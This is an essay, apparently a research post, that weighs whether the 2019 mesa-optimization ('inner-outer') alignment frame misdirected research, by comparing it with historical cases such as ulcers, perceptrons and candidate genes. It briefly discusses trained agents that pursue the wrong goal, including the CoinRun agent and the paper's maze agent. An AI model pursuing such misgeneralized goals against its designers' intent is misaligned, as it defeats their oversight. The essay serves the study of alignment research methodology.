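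An idea that deserves this kind of effort is pursuit-worthy. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, offer a general formula: Y has good reason to work on X exactly when doing so helps to achieve a set of goals Z. Much disagreement about whether something was worth pursuing comes from different choices of X, Y and Z. If Y is one researcher in 2019 and X is an analysis of learned optimizers, the standard is fairly easy to meet. It is much harder to meet if Y is most of the field and X is a plan with an outer step and an inner step, because, as in Kitcher's model, the twentieth person on an approach adds less than the first. A philosopher who wants to understand goal-directed systems and a developer who needs a safe product within five years could also give different answers about the same idea, because their goals differ.

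Laudan's test needs a record of solved problems, which a very new idea doesn't have. Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, propose criteria that depend more on an idea's promise. They cover its consistency, its explanatory power, its inferential density (roughly, how many connections hold its parts together), and its programmatic character (whether it gives researchers some idea of how to develop it further). A young idea doesn't have to do well on all of these yet, as long as it shows the potential to.

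### Continental drift in the 1920s

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. Geologists now accept plate tectonics, but whether Wegener's opponents were unreasonable depends on the evidence they had at the time. In *Rationality and irrationality in the history of continental drift* (2012), Šešelja and Erik Weber asked whether the evidence available in drift's early decades made it worth pursuing. They concluded that it did, and that dismissing drift as unworthy of pursuit was irrational.

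Wegener's contemporaries had plenty of evidence both for and against continental drift. Traces of an ice age about 280 million years ago are scattered over almost half the Earth, including some of the hottest deserts. On Wegener's map, which joined the southern continents, these traces formed a neat cluster around the South Pole. This impressed even his critics, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*. But Wegener also had to explain what pushed the continents, and he suggested the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the Moon. The University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener’s Arguments for Plate Tectonics* recounts that other scientists quickly showed these forces were far too weak.

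The lack of an adequate mechanism was a good reason not to accept Wegener's theory as it stood, but a much weaker reason not to work on it, since further work could find a better one. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, doubts that the missing mechanism explains the rejection at all. The alternatives were also in trouble. Oreskes notes that the older theory, in which the Earth shrinks as it cools, was losing ground because geologists now knew that radioactivity produces heat. In 1921 the geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building", and in 1926 Chester Longwell wrote that drift, in its general form, promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas".

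These two remarks are especially useful because the people who made them didn't know the outcome. Šešelja and Weber did, and knowing the outcome distorts judgements about which old facts to weigh, as the students' ratings of the British officers showed. Differences between countries are also informative. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) describes German opinions that ranged from violent rejection to active acceptance, while the French response was lofty and sceptical. If geologists with the same published evidence reached such different views, the evidence did not force them to ignore drift.

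Later success also doesn't show that Wegener was right in detail. Fano and Macchia describe plate tectonics as quite different from his original theory in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*. It would still have been reasonable for some geologists to work on drift in the 1920s, despite the serious mistakes in the idea.

We can ask whether the inner-outer frame was worth pursuing in 2019, and whether the ideas it is said to have crowded out were. Continental drift is more like the neglected ideas than the frame. A strong case for working on those ideas would not show that working on the frame was unreasonable, just as geologists could sensibly have studied drift and its rivals at the same time.

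### What researchers knew in June 2019

Large language models existed when Hubinger and colleagues published the 2019 paper, but they could do little. GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced that February, could continue a piece of text fairly fluently but often drifted off topic. GPT-3 came out in 2020; it was much larger and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2019 it was reasonable to imagine a future AI as an agent trained from scratch on a reward, because much of the best-known progress had come from agents that learned to play games.

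There was some evidence that networks could search internally. Hubinger and colleagues cited two systems, TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks, that plan as part of their own computation, although people had built the planning into both. They also cited experiments in which recurrent networks, which have a memory, had learned optimization algorithms. From this work they inferred that a network might learn an entire planner of this kind by itself. Nobody had shown that this happens in ordinary training, and they called the conditions for it "very poorly understood". They said they had deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples.

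"Risks from Learned Optimization" also acknowledged a weak point that critics later attacked. A footnote states the assumption that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives. It describes this assumption as reasonable, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient, and asks for further work.

By Šešelja and Straßer's criteria for whether an idea is worth pursuing, the frame did fairly well. Its definitions were consistent, it connected evolution, reinforcement learning and distributional shift, and it suggested plenty of further questions. It was weakest on explanatory power, because there were no dangerous mesa-optimizers to explain. Other informed people took the idea seriously at the time. In August 2019, before anyone could know how the frame would fare, Rohin Shah guessed about 70% for mesa-optimizers on certain assumptions, although he had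 a looser notion of them in mind. The case that it was unreasonable to work on the frame in 2019 is therefore weak. The evidence gives much less support for treating the frame as the default outline of the whole problem. Probably nobody ever decided to do that, so it is hard to say who was being unreasonable.

The critical reviewer of the 2019 paper doesn't claim that Hubinger and colleagues should have known better. He says outright that he is not considering "what it would have been reasonable to believe at the time", and that he doesn't know what he would have said when the paper came out. His review therefore bears on whether the frame was wrong and whether it did harm, and anyone who quotes it to show that Hubinger and colleagues should have known better is misusing it. However, he was writing only about eighteen months after the paper, and he objected mainly to its picture of what neural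 networks are like inside. Someone could have made that objection on the day the paper appeared.

Several of the other criticisms did not have to wait for later evidence either:

| Criticism | What it relies on | Could someone have made it in June 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward adjusts a network's parameters and need not become its goal | The update equation for REINFORCE | Yes |
| People don't maximize their brain's reward signal, and do badly when they try | Ordinary behaviour and the electrode case from 1986 | Yes |
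| Nobody can write an objective that stays safe under strong optimization | A long record of failed attempts | Partly, as the record was shorter |
| The frame's users drew bad conclusions from it | What they wrote after adopting it | No |
| Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models behave | Models from the 2020s | No |

Someone could have made most of Turner's main arguments in 2019, so dismissing them as hindsight would be unfair. Researchers had the equation, but its importance wasn't necessarily easy to see. Students who knew that the British had won thought they would have found the officers' caution important even without knowing the outcome. Similarly, Richard Ngo's 2020 remark about the role of an objective function stands out to readers who know what Turner wrote two years later, but it may have seemed fairly minor before then.

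### When hindsight flatters the frame

Defenders of the frame can make the same kind of mistake. When a new AI system does something surprising, they can easily describe it afterwards in the frame's vocabulary and then count it as something the frame predicted.

The CoinRun agent closely resembles the 2019 paper's maze agent, which looks for red objects instead of doors. The paper deserves credit for describing this kind of failure clearly before the experiment. But it also allowed that the maze agent might go to the blue doors or, as a footnote adds, fail to generalize at all, so a CoinRun agent that had gone after the coin would not have counted against the paper.

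Changes in the definitions make this problem worse. Under the 2025 wording, inner alignment means ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways, which covers far more failures than the 2019 wording did. Someone who uses the newer definition to credit the 2019 paper with foreseeing a new failure is crediting it with a prediction it did not make. A fairer test is to ask which results were ruled out by the wording researchers used beforehand. The maze example ruled out almost nothing, but the claim that ordinary training will tend to produce networks that search internally rules out considerably more, because interpretability researchers could look inside the networks and find no search.

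## What was found when similar accusations in other sciences were examined?

Scientists in other fields have made accusations similar to Turner's and Pope's, some of them old enough for historians to have checked. Two well-known stories are that doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress for thirty years while ignoring the bacteria responsible, and that a single book halted research on neural networks. Geneticists complain that psychiatrists spent years studying "depression genes" with no particular connection to depression, and some Alzheimer's researchers complain that their field focused almost entirely on one protein. Only the complaint about depression genes has led to a clear verdict, and that verdict covers less than it seems to. In the ulcer and neural network cases, people who checked the records found that most researchers had left before the event that supposedly drove them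 away.

### One study and thirty lost years

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. Until the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on acid, stress or a mixture of causes, and treated them mainly by reducing acid. Then two doctors in Australia, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, identified a spiral bacterium, now known as *Helicobacter pylori*, in patients' stomachs. It turned out to be the main cause of ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

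The usual explanation for the delay is a study by Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist. In 1954 Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. According to this account, which comes mainly from Warren and Marshall, the study convinced the profession that bacteria could not live in the human stomach, and hardly anyone looked for them again for decades. Kevin Zollman used the episode to illustrate his model of communities that share misleading results too widely, and on his reading no individual doctor did anything wrong.

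Two re-examinations have weakened this account. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, asked whether Palmer's result deserved so much trust. Palmer had coloured his samples with haematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure very well but these bacteria poorly. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which laboratories had long used to find similar bacteria in syphilis. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. They also suspect that the real problem was that too little information reached the people who needed it, the reverse of the problem Zollman described.

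Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, asked whether anyone was still studying bacteria as a cause of ulcers when Palmer published. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953 and found 162 they could use. They searched these for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochaetes are spiral bacteria) and read every matching passage. Only four articles mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" appeared in 145.

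A wider search of the same database gives a rough before-and-after comparison. Of 2,579 entries on peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, 10 contained a word beginning with "bacter". Of 3,251 entries from 1954 to 1964, 13 did. The share was about 0.4% in both periods, so the figures show no collapse after Palmer. Most of the first ten entries were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers, and some dealt with infections that followed a perforated ulcer.

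The search covered only English-language articles, most of them American, and software had indexed 80 of the 186 articles in the first search without a human check, so some relevant ones may be missing. Because the search begins in 1943, it also can't show whether the hypothesis had recently declined or had always been marginal. Radomski and colleagues leave both possibilities open. But they point out that nobody had documented Palmer's supposed influence, and anyone who still believes in it now needs to identify bacterial researchers he discouraged.

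### Bacteria in plain view

The dominant belief that acid and stress cause ulcers may still have turned doctors away from the bacterial hypothesis, even though Palmer's study didn't. If they had dropped the hypothesis before there was a large study against it, they must have had some other reason, and that belief is an obvious candidate.

The early bacterial researchers had also done their own cause a good deal of harm. One blamed an intestinal bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci living in and around the mouth, and advised surgeons to remove the infected sites, which could include teeth or tonsils. His results did not replicate either, and surgeons could not remove every infected site. By 1940 his theory had lost its credibility. The bacterial hypothesis had therefore received a reasonably fair test, but the researchers had tested the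 wrong bacteria.

Meanwhile, the rival approach was producing results. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity could cause ulcers by itself, and in 1943 he introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. According to Radomski and colleagues, the operation remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Stress became a more popular explanation during the Second World War, when ulcers increased sharply among soldiers. Many researchers had also stopped looking for a single cause. One theory from 1950 compared the patient's resistance with the combined effect of factors that promote ulcers. It listed personality, emotional strain and heredity among these factors, but not bacteria.

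The best evidence that this way of thinking misled people is that researchers found bacteria in stomachs both before and after Palmer, but usually took them to be accidental or a result of the ulcer, and went on believing that healthy stomachs are sterile. The epidemiologist George Davey Smith, whom Radomski and colleagues quote, argues that the stress model kept people from building on the bacterial theory and so led them away from antibiotics. This looks rather like the fixation of the chess players who kept returning to the familiar checkmate, except that it lasted for decades and involved thousands of people.

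The dominant view also led to treatments that helped patients a great deal. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, treatments that neutralized or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% on placebo, but the ulcers tended to come back when treatment stopped. *From dyspepsia to Helicobacter* (Pollock, 2014) describes the same limitation in a drug from 1976, which healed ulcers only as long as patients took it. Treatments that work this well give doctors little reason to look for another cause. In the chess experiments too, fixation was most dangerous when the familiar idea worked fairly well.

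Nobody disputes that the acid and stress view was wrong about the main cause, since removing the bacterium cures most ulcers for good. It is much less clear how long that view delayed the discovery. Doctors in the 1950s had antibiotics and silver stains, and a Greek general practitioner, John Lykoudis, was treating ulcers with antibiotics by the end of the decade. But people who did believe in bacteria had spent years on the wrong ones, and nobody grew *Helicobacter pylori* in a laboratory until 1982. If the profession had been more open-minded, the discovery might have come five years earlier or twenty-five. Historians can't tell which from the archives, because nobody did the research that would settle it.

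### A proof about one layer

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press event in Washington for the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A computer simulation of the machine learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious. This irritated many researchers in the rival school, symbolic AI, who tried to produce intelligence by writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

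The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Some easy-looking tasks are beyond it. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it needs

w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t.

The machine must output "no" when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative, and 2t is at least as large as t. Since w₁ + w₂ is above 2t, it is also above t, and the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1. Training can't fix this, but an extra layer of units between input and output would. In the 1960s, nobody had a good method for training such a network.

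In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of limits like this one. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the work to networks with more layers would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it. Readers widely took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. When networks came back in the 1980s, after researchers had learned to train several layers, people blamed the book for holding the field back. The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reproduces an essay in which Papert retells this version as a fairy tale. In it, symbolic AI is the jealous sister who wants all of the defence department's research money, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen she sends to kill Snow White.

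Minsky had earlier been content with the role. In 1981 he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, and that "our book put a stop to those".

### Who was left to stop?

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran went to the United States in 1989 to interview the people involved, including Minsky, leaders of two rival neural network groups, and two officials who had handled research money at the Office of Naval Research. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, established what the three main groups were doing when *Perceptrons* came out:

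- Bernard Widrow had run into trouble with neural network machines in the mid-1960s. He and his colleagues had already spent a few years applying one of their learning methods to antennas and telephone systems, with some success.
- Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when the funding for its machine ran out in 1966. By 1969 it was building a robot within symbolic AI.
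- Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons. He had wanted a much larger machine but could not get the money for it.

Marvin Denicoff, one of the officials, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book. Denicoff's office could offer a project forty or fifty thousand dollars, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, had chosen symbolic AI. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell instead blamed an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited its funding to research with direct military relevance. He remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year disappearing afterward. The two accounts don't fit together very well, but the book isn't the cause of the lost funding in either.

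So the book can't have emptied a field that had already lost two of its three main groups. But Olazaran stresses that many of its arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and contributed to the crisis. Minsky and Rosenblatt had been quarrelling at conferences since the late 1950s, and Minsky and Papert decided to write the book around 1963. A publication that appeared too late to cause a decline may therefore contain ideas that helped cause it. The same caution applies to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, since people were already discussing learned optimizers before it appeared.

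The neural network researchers also understood the mathematics. Rosenblatt had openly described the limits of the one-layer machine. Widrow told Olazaran that he found the results in Minsky and Papert's book "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was working with more complicated networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had treated an interim step as the finished design. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the sweeping interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established discipline with its own funding and authority, and the interpretation helped justify that position.

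Research on neural networks also continued through the 1970s. Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg, Geoffrey Hinton, Kunihiko Fukushima and others worked on them, often to study the brain or memory, and more of the researchers were in Europe than before. But for a while, neural networks were no longer a rival programme for building intelligent machines. Grossberg, a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, complained of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

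Marshall Yovits, the other official, did not think neural networks would have made much more progress with more money and goodwill. He said that Rosenblatt lived at the wrong time, that the necessary hardware was not available, and that a large machine would have been pointless. Denicoff thought that most programmes make nearly all their progress in the first few years, and he had lost count of the researchers who told him they needed just one more year. Both may be right, but they worked for the office that had declined to pay for a larger machine, and people who were in charge of something that went wrong tend to say afterwards that nobody could have done better. All these interviews also took place twenty years after the book, when everyone knew that interest in neural networks had revived.

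Olazaran doesn't try to settle the question. He belongs to a school of sociology that refuses to explain the end of a scientific dispute by the winners' technical superiority, since their superiority was the thing in dispute. This makes him fair to the losers and good at showing that the proofs didn't force people to abandon the whole approach, but it gives him no way to estimate what the losers would have achieved. Somebody might have worked out ten years sooner how to train several layers, but might then have had to wait for computers fast enough to make it useful.

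Opinion of the case has also changed with the technology. In the mid-1970s, the turn away from perceptrons could seem like good judgement. Today the same decision looks terrible because the most capable AI systems are neural networks. This change of opinion did not require any new documents about the 1960s.

### Eighteen genes and a random draw

Depression runs in families, so psychiatrists wanted to know which genes contribute to it. For years many of them used the candidate-gene method, in which they picked a gene that seemed biologically relevant, such as one involved in transporting the brain chemical serotonin, and compared how often people with and without depression carried a particular variant. Some looked for interactions, in which a variant matters only for people who have been through something stressful. The frame behind this method was the assumption that a few genes have large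 effects and that researchers knew enough about the brain to guess which ones.

Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested that assumption in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each in connection with depression, then looked for effects in large existing datasets, with samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Keller said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that, as a set, these genes were no more related to depression than any random gene. Border and colleagues concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that the many positive findings were probably false positives.

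A whole literature can go wrong this way without any dishonesty. Suppose researchers test 1,000 gene variants, of which 10 have a real effect, and their test wrongly flags 5% of the variants that have no effect. If their samples are so small that they detect only one real effect in ten, they will find about 1 of the 10 real variants and about 50 of the 990 others, so roughly 98% of their discoveries will be false. These numbers are invented, but candidate-gene studies often used samples orders of magnitude smaller than those of 2019. Replications had already suggested a problem. In one earlier count of gene-environment studies, only 27% of replication attempts were positive, and the failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones.

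Defenders of candidate genes argued that the large studies with negative results measure depression crudely, leave out some types of genetic variant, and ignore the patient's circumstances. Border and colleagues therefore tested several definitions of depression, and looked for interactions with the environment as well as the effects of genes alone. The large effects that researchers had reported from small studies using ordinary measures should have been easy to see, though a determined defender can still say that the right environment or the right kind of depression was missing.

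The comparison with random genes is the cleverest part of the design. Depression involves a great many genes with tiny effects, so almost any gene might show a slight association in a large enough sample, and finding one for a candidate gene would prove little. If the frame was right, genes chosen by experts should have shown stronger associations than genes chosen without expertise, and random selection is a fair way to represent the latter. Border and his colleagues could compute this baseline, which people have to imagine in most disputes about frames.

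Their result settles whether the frame was right, but the damage is harder to estimate. Keller said that geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, while researchers in other fields, including psychology, kept publishing candidate-gene studies. These later studies are therefore much harder to excuse than the earliest ones, which scientists did before they could cheaply measure variants across the whole genome. The 2019 paper doesn't include an estimate of the harm, which would have to start from when a better method became available and count how many of the people still studying candidate genes could have used it.

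### One protein for Alzheimer's

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta and tangles of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid leads to the tangles, the death of brain cells and the dementia. The best evidence for this is that, in some families, mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause the disease in middle age.

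Critics say that believers in the amyloid hypothesis crowded out researchers with other ideas. In more than two dozen interviews with the journalist Sharon Begley, for the medical news site STAT in 2019, such researchers said reviewers had rejected their papers and grant applications out of loyalty to amyloid. We would expect accounts like these if reviewers had been unfair, but they come from the people who were rejected, and most grant applications on any subject fail. A proper check would compare how reviewers scored amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality.

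For years the trials seemed to support the critics. One drug after another reduced the production of amyloid, or helped the body clear it, without helping patients. Defenders could always answer that a drug had removed too little amyloid or had been given too late, so it became hard to imagine a result that would count against their view.

Two antibodies then slowed the disease slightly. In the main trial of lecanemab, published in 2022, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, the treated group worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66, which is a 27% slower decline but a difference of only 0.45 points. Donanemab produced a difference of about 0.7 points on the same scale in a 2023 trial of 1,736 people. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. These results make it very hard to claim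 that amyloid is irrelevant, but they are much weaker evidence against the view that it is one cause among several and never deserved most of the research effort.

The best-known scandal in the field has little bearing on this. A 2006 paper in *Nature* reported that one form of amyloid impaired memory in rats. In 2022, an investigation by the magazine *Science* described signs of manipulated images in the paper, and *Nature* published the retraction in June 2024. The retraction undermines work on that one form, but not the evidence from the inherited mutations, which researchers had found long before, or from the two antibody trials.

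Results from 2025 have not settled the matter either. In a long-running study of people with inherited mutations, the 22 participants who had taken an amyloid-clearing antibody the longest had about half the expected risk of developing symptoms. That would fit the defenders' argument for treating people earlier, although an estimate from 22 people is very imprecise. In November, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that some researchers hoped would help by acting on metabolism and inflammation, had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials. Critics of amyloid can fairly reply that one failure is weak evidence against the other alternatives, just as amyloid's defenders used to argue about their own early failures.

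It is too early for an overall verdict because research on both sides is still under way. No neglected approach has yet produced a treatment that works much better than the antibodies, whereas Warren and Marshall eventually had a better treatment for ulcers. The amyloid hypothesis has also become less definite. Some supporters now say only that amyloid starts a process that later continues without it, so a treatment's failure in patients who already have symptoms is now only weak evidence against their view.

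### Wrong and harmful are different verdicts

| Dominant idea | Was it wrong? | Did it hold the field back? |
|---|---|---|
| Acid and stress cause ulcers | Yes, about the main cause | Probably, but nobody can say by how much |
| Neural networks are a dead end | Yes, although the proofs about one layer were correct | Probably somewhat, with money and hardware as other causes |
| Experts can guess the genes for depression | Yes, for the 18 best-known genes | It wasted effort, but nobody has measured the loss |
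| Amyloid build-up drives Alzheimer's | Partly open | Open |

The first question has a clear answer wherever a decisive test was possible. Border and his colleagues had an unusually easy target because the frame they tested included the claim that specific genes mattered more than others. The inner-outer frame includes only one claim that could be tested this way, the 2019 expectation that ordinary training will tend to produce networks that search internally. Testing it would provide very little evidence about whether Christiano's two-step plan was a good way to organize research, just as the discovery of *Helicobacter pylori* doesn't show how many years were lost to the acid theory.

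The second question remains unanswered in every row, even where the idea was plainly wrong. The ulcer case comes closest to an answer because the neglected approach eventually succeeded, which at least proves that a workable alternative existed. Critics of the inner-outer frame can't yet point to an equivalent success.

In both of the detailed histories, dated records also showed that the decline had started before the single dramatic publication people blamed for it. It would be easy to make the same mistake about the 2019 paper in alignment research. Anyone who claims that this paper turned researchers away from studying how training forms values should be able to name some who were studying it before June 2019 and then stopped. If there were none, the frame may still have discouraged newcomers, but that is a different accusation and needs different evidence.

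Who tells the story also matters. Warren and Marshall, who had a strong incentive to emphasize how stubborn their opponents had been, were the main source for the legend about Palmer. Olazaran found that researchers rewrote the official history of the perceptron dispute after neural networks revived. In alignment, the fullest accounts of how the frame affected the field come from Turner and Pope, who were promoting an alternative. This is a reason to prefer records from the time, though not a reason to disbelieve Turner and Pope.

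### The frames nobody writes about

All four cases are famous because something went wrong, or seemed to. A list of famous failures makes dominant ideas look far more dangerous than they are, just as a list of plane crashes makes flying look riskier than it is.

Selective coverage can make dominant ideas look far more harmful than they are. Suppose 1,000 ideas each dominated a field for a while, and 50 of them did serious harm. Historians and journalists write about 40% of the harmful ones, because they make good stories, but only 1% of the other 950. The literature then contains 20 harmful cases and about 10 harmless ones, so a reader would conclude that two-thirds of dominant ideas do serious harm, when the true figure is 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the literature will overstate the share of harmful ideas whenever they are written about much more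 often than harmless ones.

Frames that seemed to fail for a while but recovered rarely appear on such lists. Newton's law of gravity seemed to fail for the moon until someone found the right way to apply it, and nobody now accuses it of misdirecting astronomy. The rival ideas it might have displaced are also missing from the record, because most of them were probably worthless, as many neglected ideas are.

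Radomski and colleagues also looked for other cases in which a whole community prematurely dropped or ignored the better hypothesis, and they describe such cases as quite rare. Their most prominent examples are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. They argue that some scientists usually hold out, and the resulting controversy keeps the idea alive. Alignment researchers have been arguing in public about the inner-outer frame since about eighteen months after the 2019 paper, which fits this usual pattern of controversy better than the rare one.

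The bias can also run the other way and hide cases where a field dropped a good idea. People know about the bacterial theory of ulcers because Warren and Marshall revived it. If nobody revives a dropped idea, there is no case to study, so we can't use the number of known examples to estimate how often this happens.

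## How can a harmful framework be told from one that was merely outgrown?

Scientists replace good frameworks as well as bad ones, often because the good ones led them to something better. A framework was merely outgrown if it helped researchers, or at least did no net harm, while they used it, and harmful if it left them further behind than a stated alternative would have. The answer can therefore depend on which of the four baselines serves as the alternative. The two cases are easy to confuse afterwards, because in both, researchers use a new vocabulary and regard the old one as a mistake.

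In the 1970s, philosophers of science proposed two tests for whether a line of research is healthy, and these are the nearest they have to a test for this difference. Imre Lakatos asked whether the research predicts new facts, and Larry Laudan asked how well it solves problems. Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Lecture 14* (2020) that both were describing frameworks that, unlike Kuhn's paradigms, need not dominate a field or inspire something like faith. The inner-outer frame is this more modest kind of framework.

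### New facts or new patches

Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions, surrounded by a "protective belt" of extra hypotheses. If a planet strays from the orbit astronomers expect from Newton's laws, they keep the laws, which are the core, and adjust the belt, perhaps by supposing that an unseen body is pulling on the planet. Lakatos thought this was legitimate as long as the programme was progressive, meaning that its successive theories predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if it yields no such predictions, or if they keep failing and its supporters only explain events after they happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Halley's comet as one of his main examples of success, because it returned when Edmond Halley had calculated from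 Newton's theory that it would.

Lakatos later adopted a broader idea of a new fact from his co-author Elie Zahar. A fact that everyone already knows can count as new if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. For example, general relativity explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century, but Einstein had built the theory to solve other problems.

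The inner-outer frame consists mostly of definitions, so it predicts few facts of either kind. Lakatos had another version of the test for such work, which he applied to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how evidence can partly confirm a scientific theory. The attempt raised smaller problems, and solving some of those raised smaller ones still. The project looked busy and successful to the people working on it, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos did not object when a programme ended up solving a more interesting problem than the one it started with, but he called the shift degenerating when the new problems were less interesting. In the extreme case, a programme's members work only on problems they created themselves. Applying this test to alignment means checking whether work on defining mesa-optimizers helped people who wanted AI to do what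 its designers intend, or only other people who were defining mesa-optimizers.

A programme that fails either version of the test may still recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the programme that tried to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one that tried to explain them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between older generations and their own children and grandchildren, which heredity could not explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

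Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, argued that the possibility of recovery creates a dilemma for the test. If it requires scientists to leave degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If it only grades programmes and lets scientists carry on as before, it is hard to distinguish from having no rules at all. Lakatos chose to grade programmes without advising scientists whether to leave them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his surviving letters contain no developed answer to Feyerabend.

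This is less of a problem for someone judging the past, who doesn't have to advise anyone, but a frame that seems to have failed could still recover. Lakatos wrote, in a 1971 essay reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, that one can be "wise" only after the event and that a programme lagging badly behind may still make a comeback. A frame from 2019 is young compared with his examples.

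Even a reliable test of progress would not show whether a framework did harm. Lakatos compared programmes that people worked on, and an idea that nobody pursued has made no predictions, so it can't do better in the comparison than the frame that displaced it. He also allowed that brilliant scholars with rich backers might advance almost any programme, so a progressive record may owe as much to talent and money as to the framework.

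### Counting solved problems

Laudan's rule is that it is rational to pursue whichever tradition is progressing fastest, so applying it requires a way to measure progress. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a critical discussion of his theory, says the measure depends on the number and importance of the problems solved. *Progress in Measurement Theory* quotes Laudan as saying that the important anomalies and conceptual problems a theory generates also affect its standing. His approach suits a frame made of definitions better than Lakatos's, which looks for new facts. If researchers spent years arguing about what counts as a mesa-optimizer, that could count against the frame under Laudan's approach even if no experiment had gone wrong.

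Which framework solves problems faster can depend on whether the rate is measured per year or per researcher-year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 researchers using framework A solve 20 problems in five years, while 2 researchers using framework B solve 2 equally important ones. A solves 4 problems a year and B solves 0.4, so A is ten times as fast. But A used 250 researcher-years and B used 10, so A solved 0.08 problems per researcher-year and B solved 0.2, which makes B two and a half times as productive. Neither figure shows how B would have done with 50 people, since its first two problems may have been its easiest.

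The importance of a problem also depends on who is judging. People who see a wrong goal in the CoinRun agent will rate its failure as more important than people who see a fault in the training data do. Von Eckardt (1990) raised another objection to Laudan's rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing particularly in mind.

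### Carnot's engine

In the early nineteenth century many scientists believed that heat was caloric, an indestructible fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. No such fluid exists. Yet in 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to find a limit on how much work any heat engine can do, and engineers still rely on that limit.

Carnot thought that caloric drives an engine by flowing from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, much as falling water drives a wheel, and that none of it disappears on the way. He imagined an ideal engine that can run backwards. If it does 25 units of work while 100 units of heat flow from the boiler to the condenser, then in reverse it uses 25 units of work to put the 100 units of heat back. A better engine that got 30 units of work from the same flow could use 25 of them to drive the ideal engine backwards. All the heat would then be back in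 the boiler, and 5 units of work would have come from nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine of any design can beat the ideal one.

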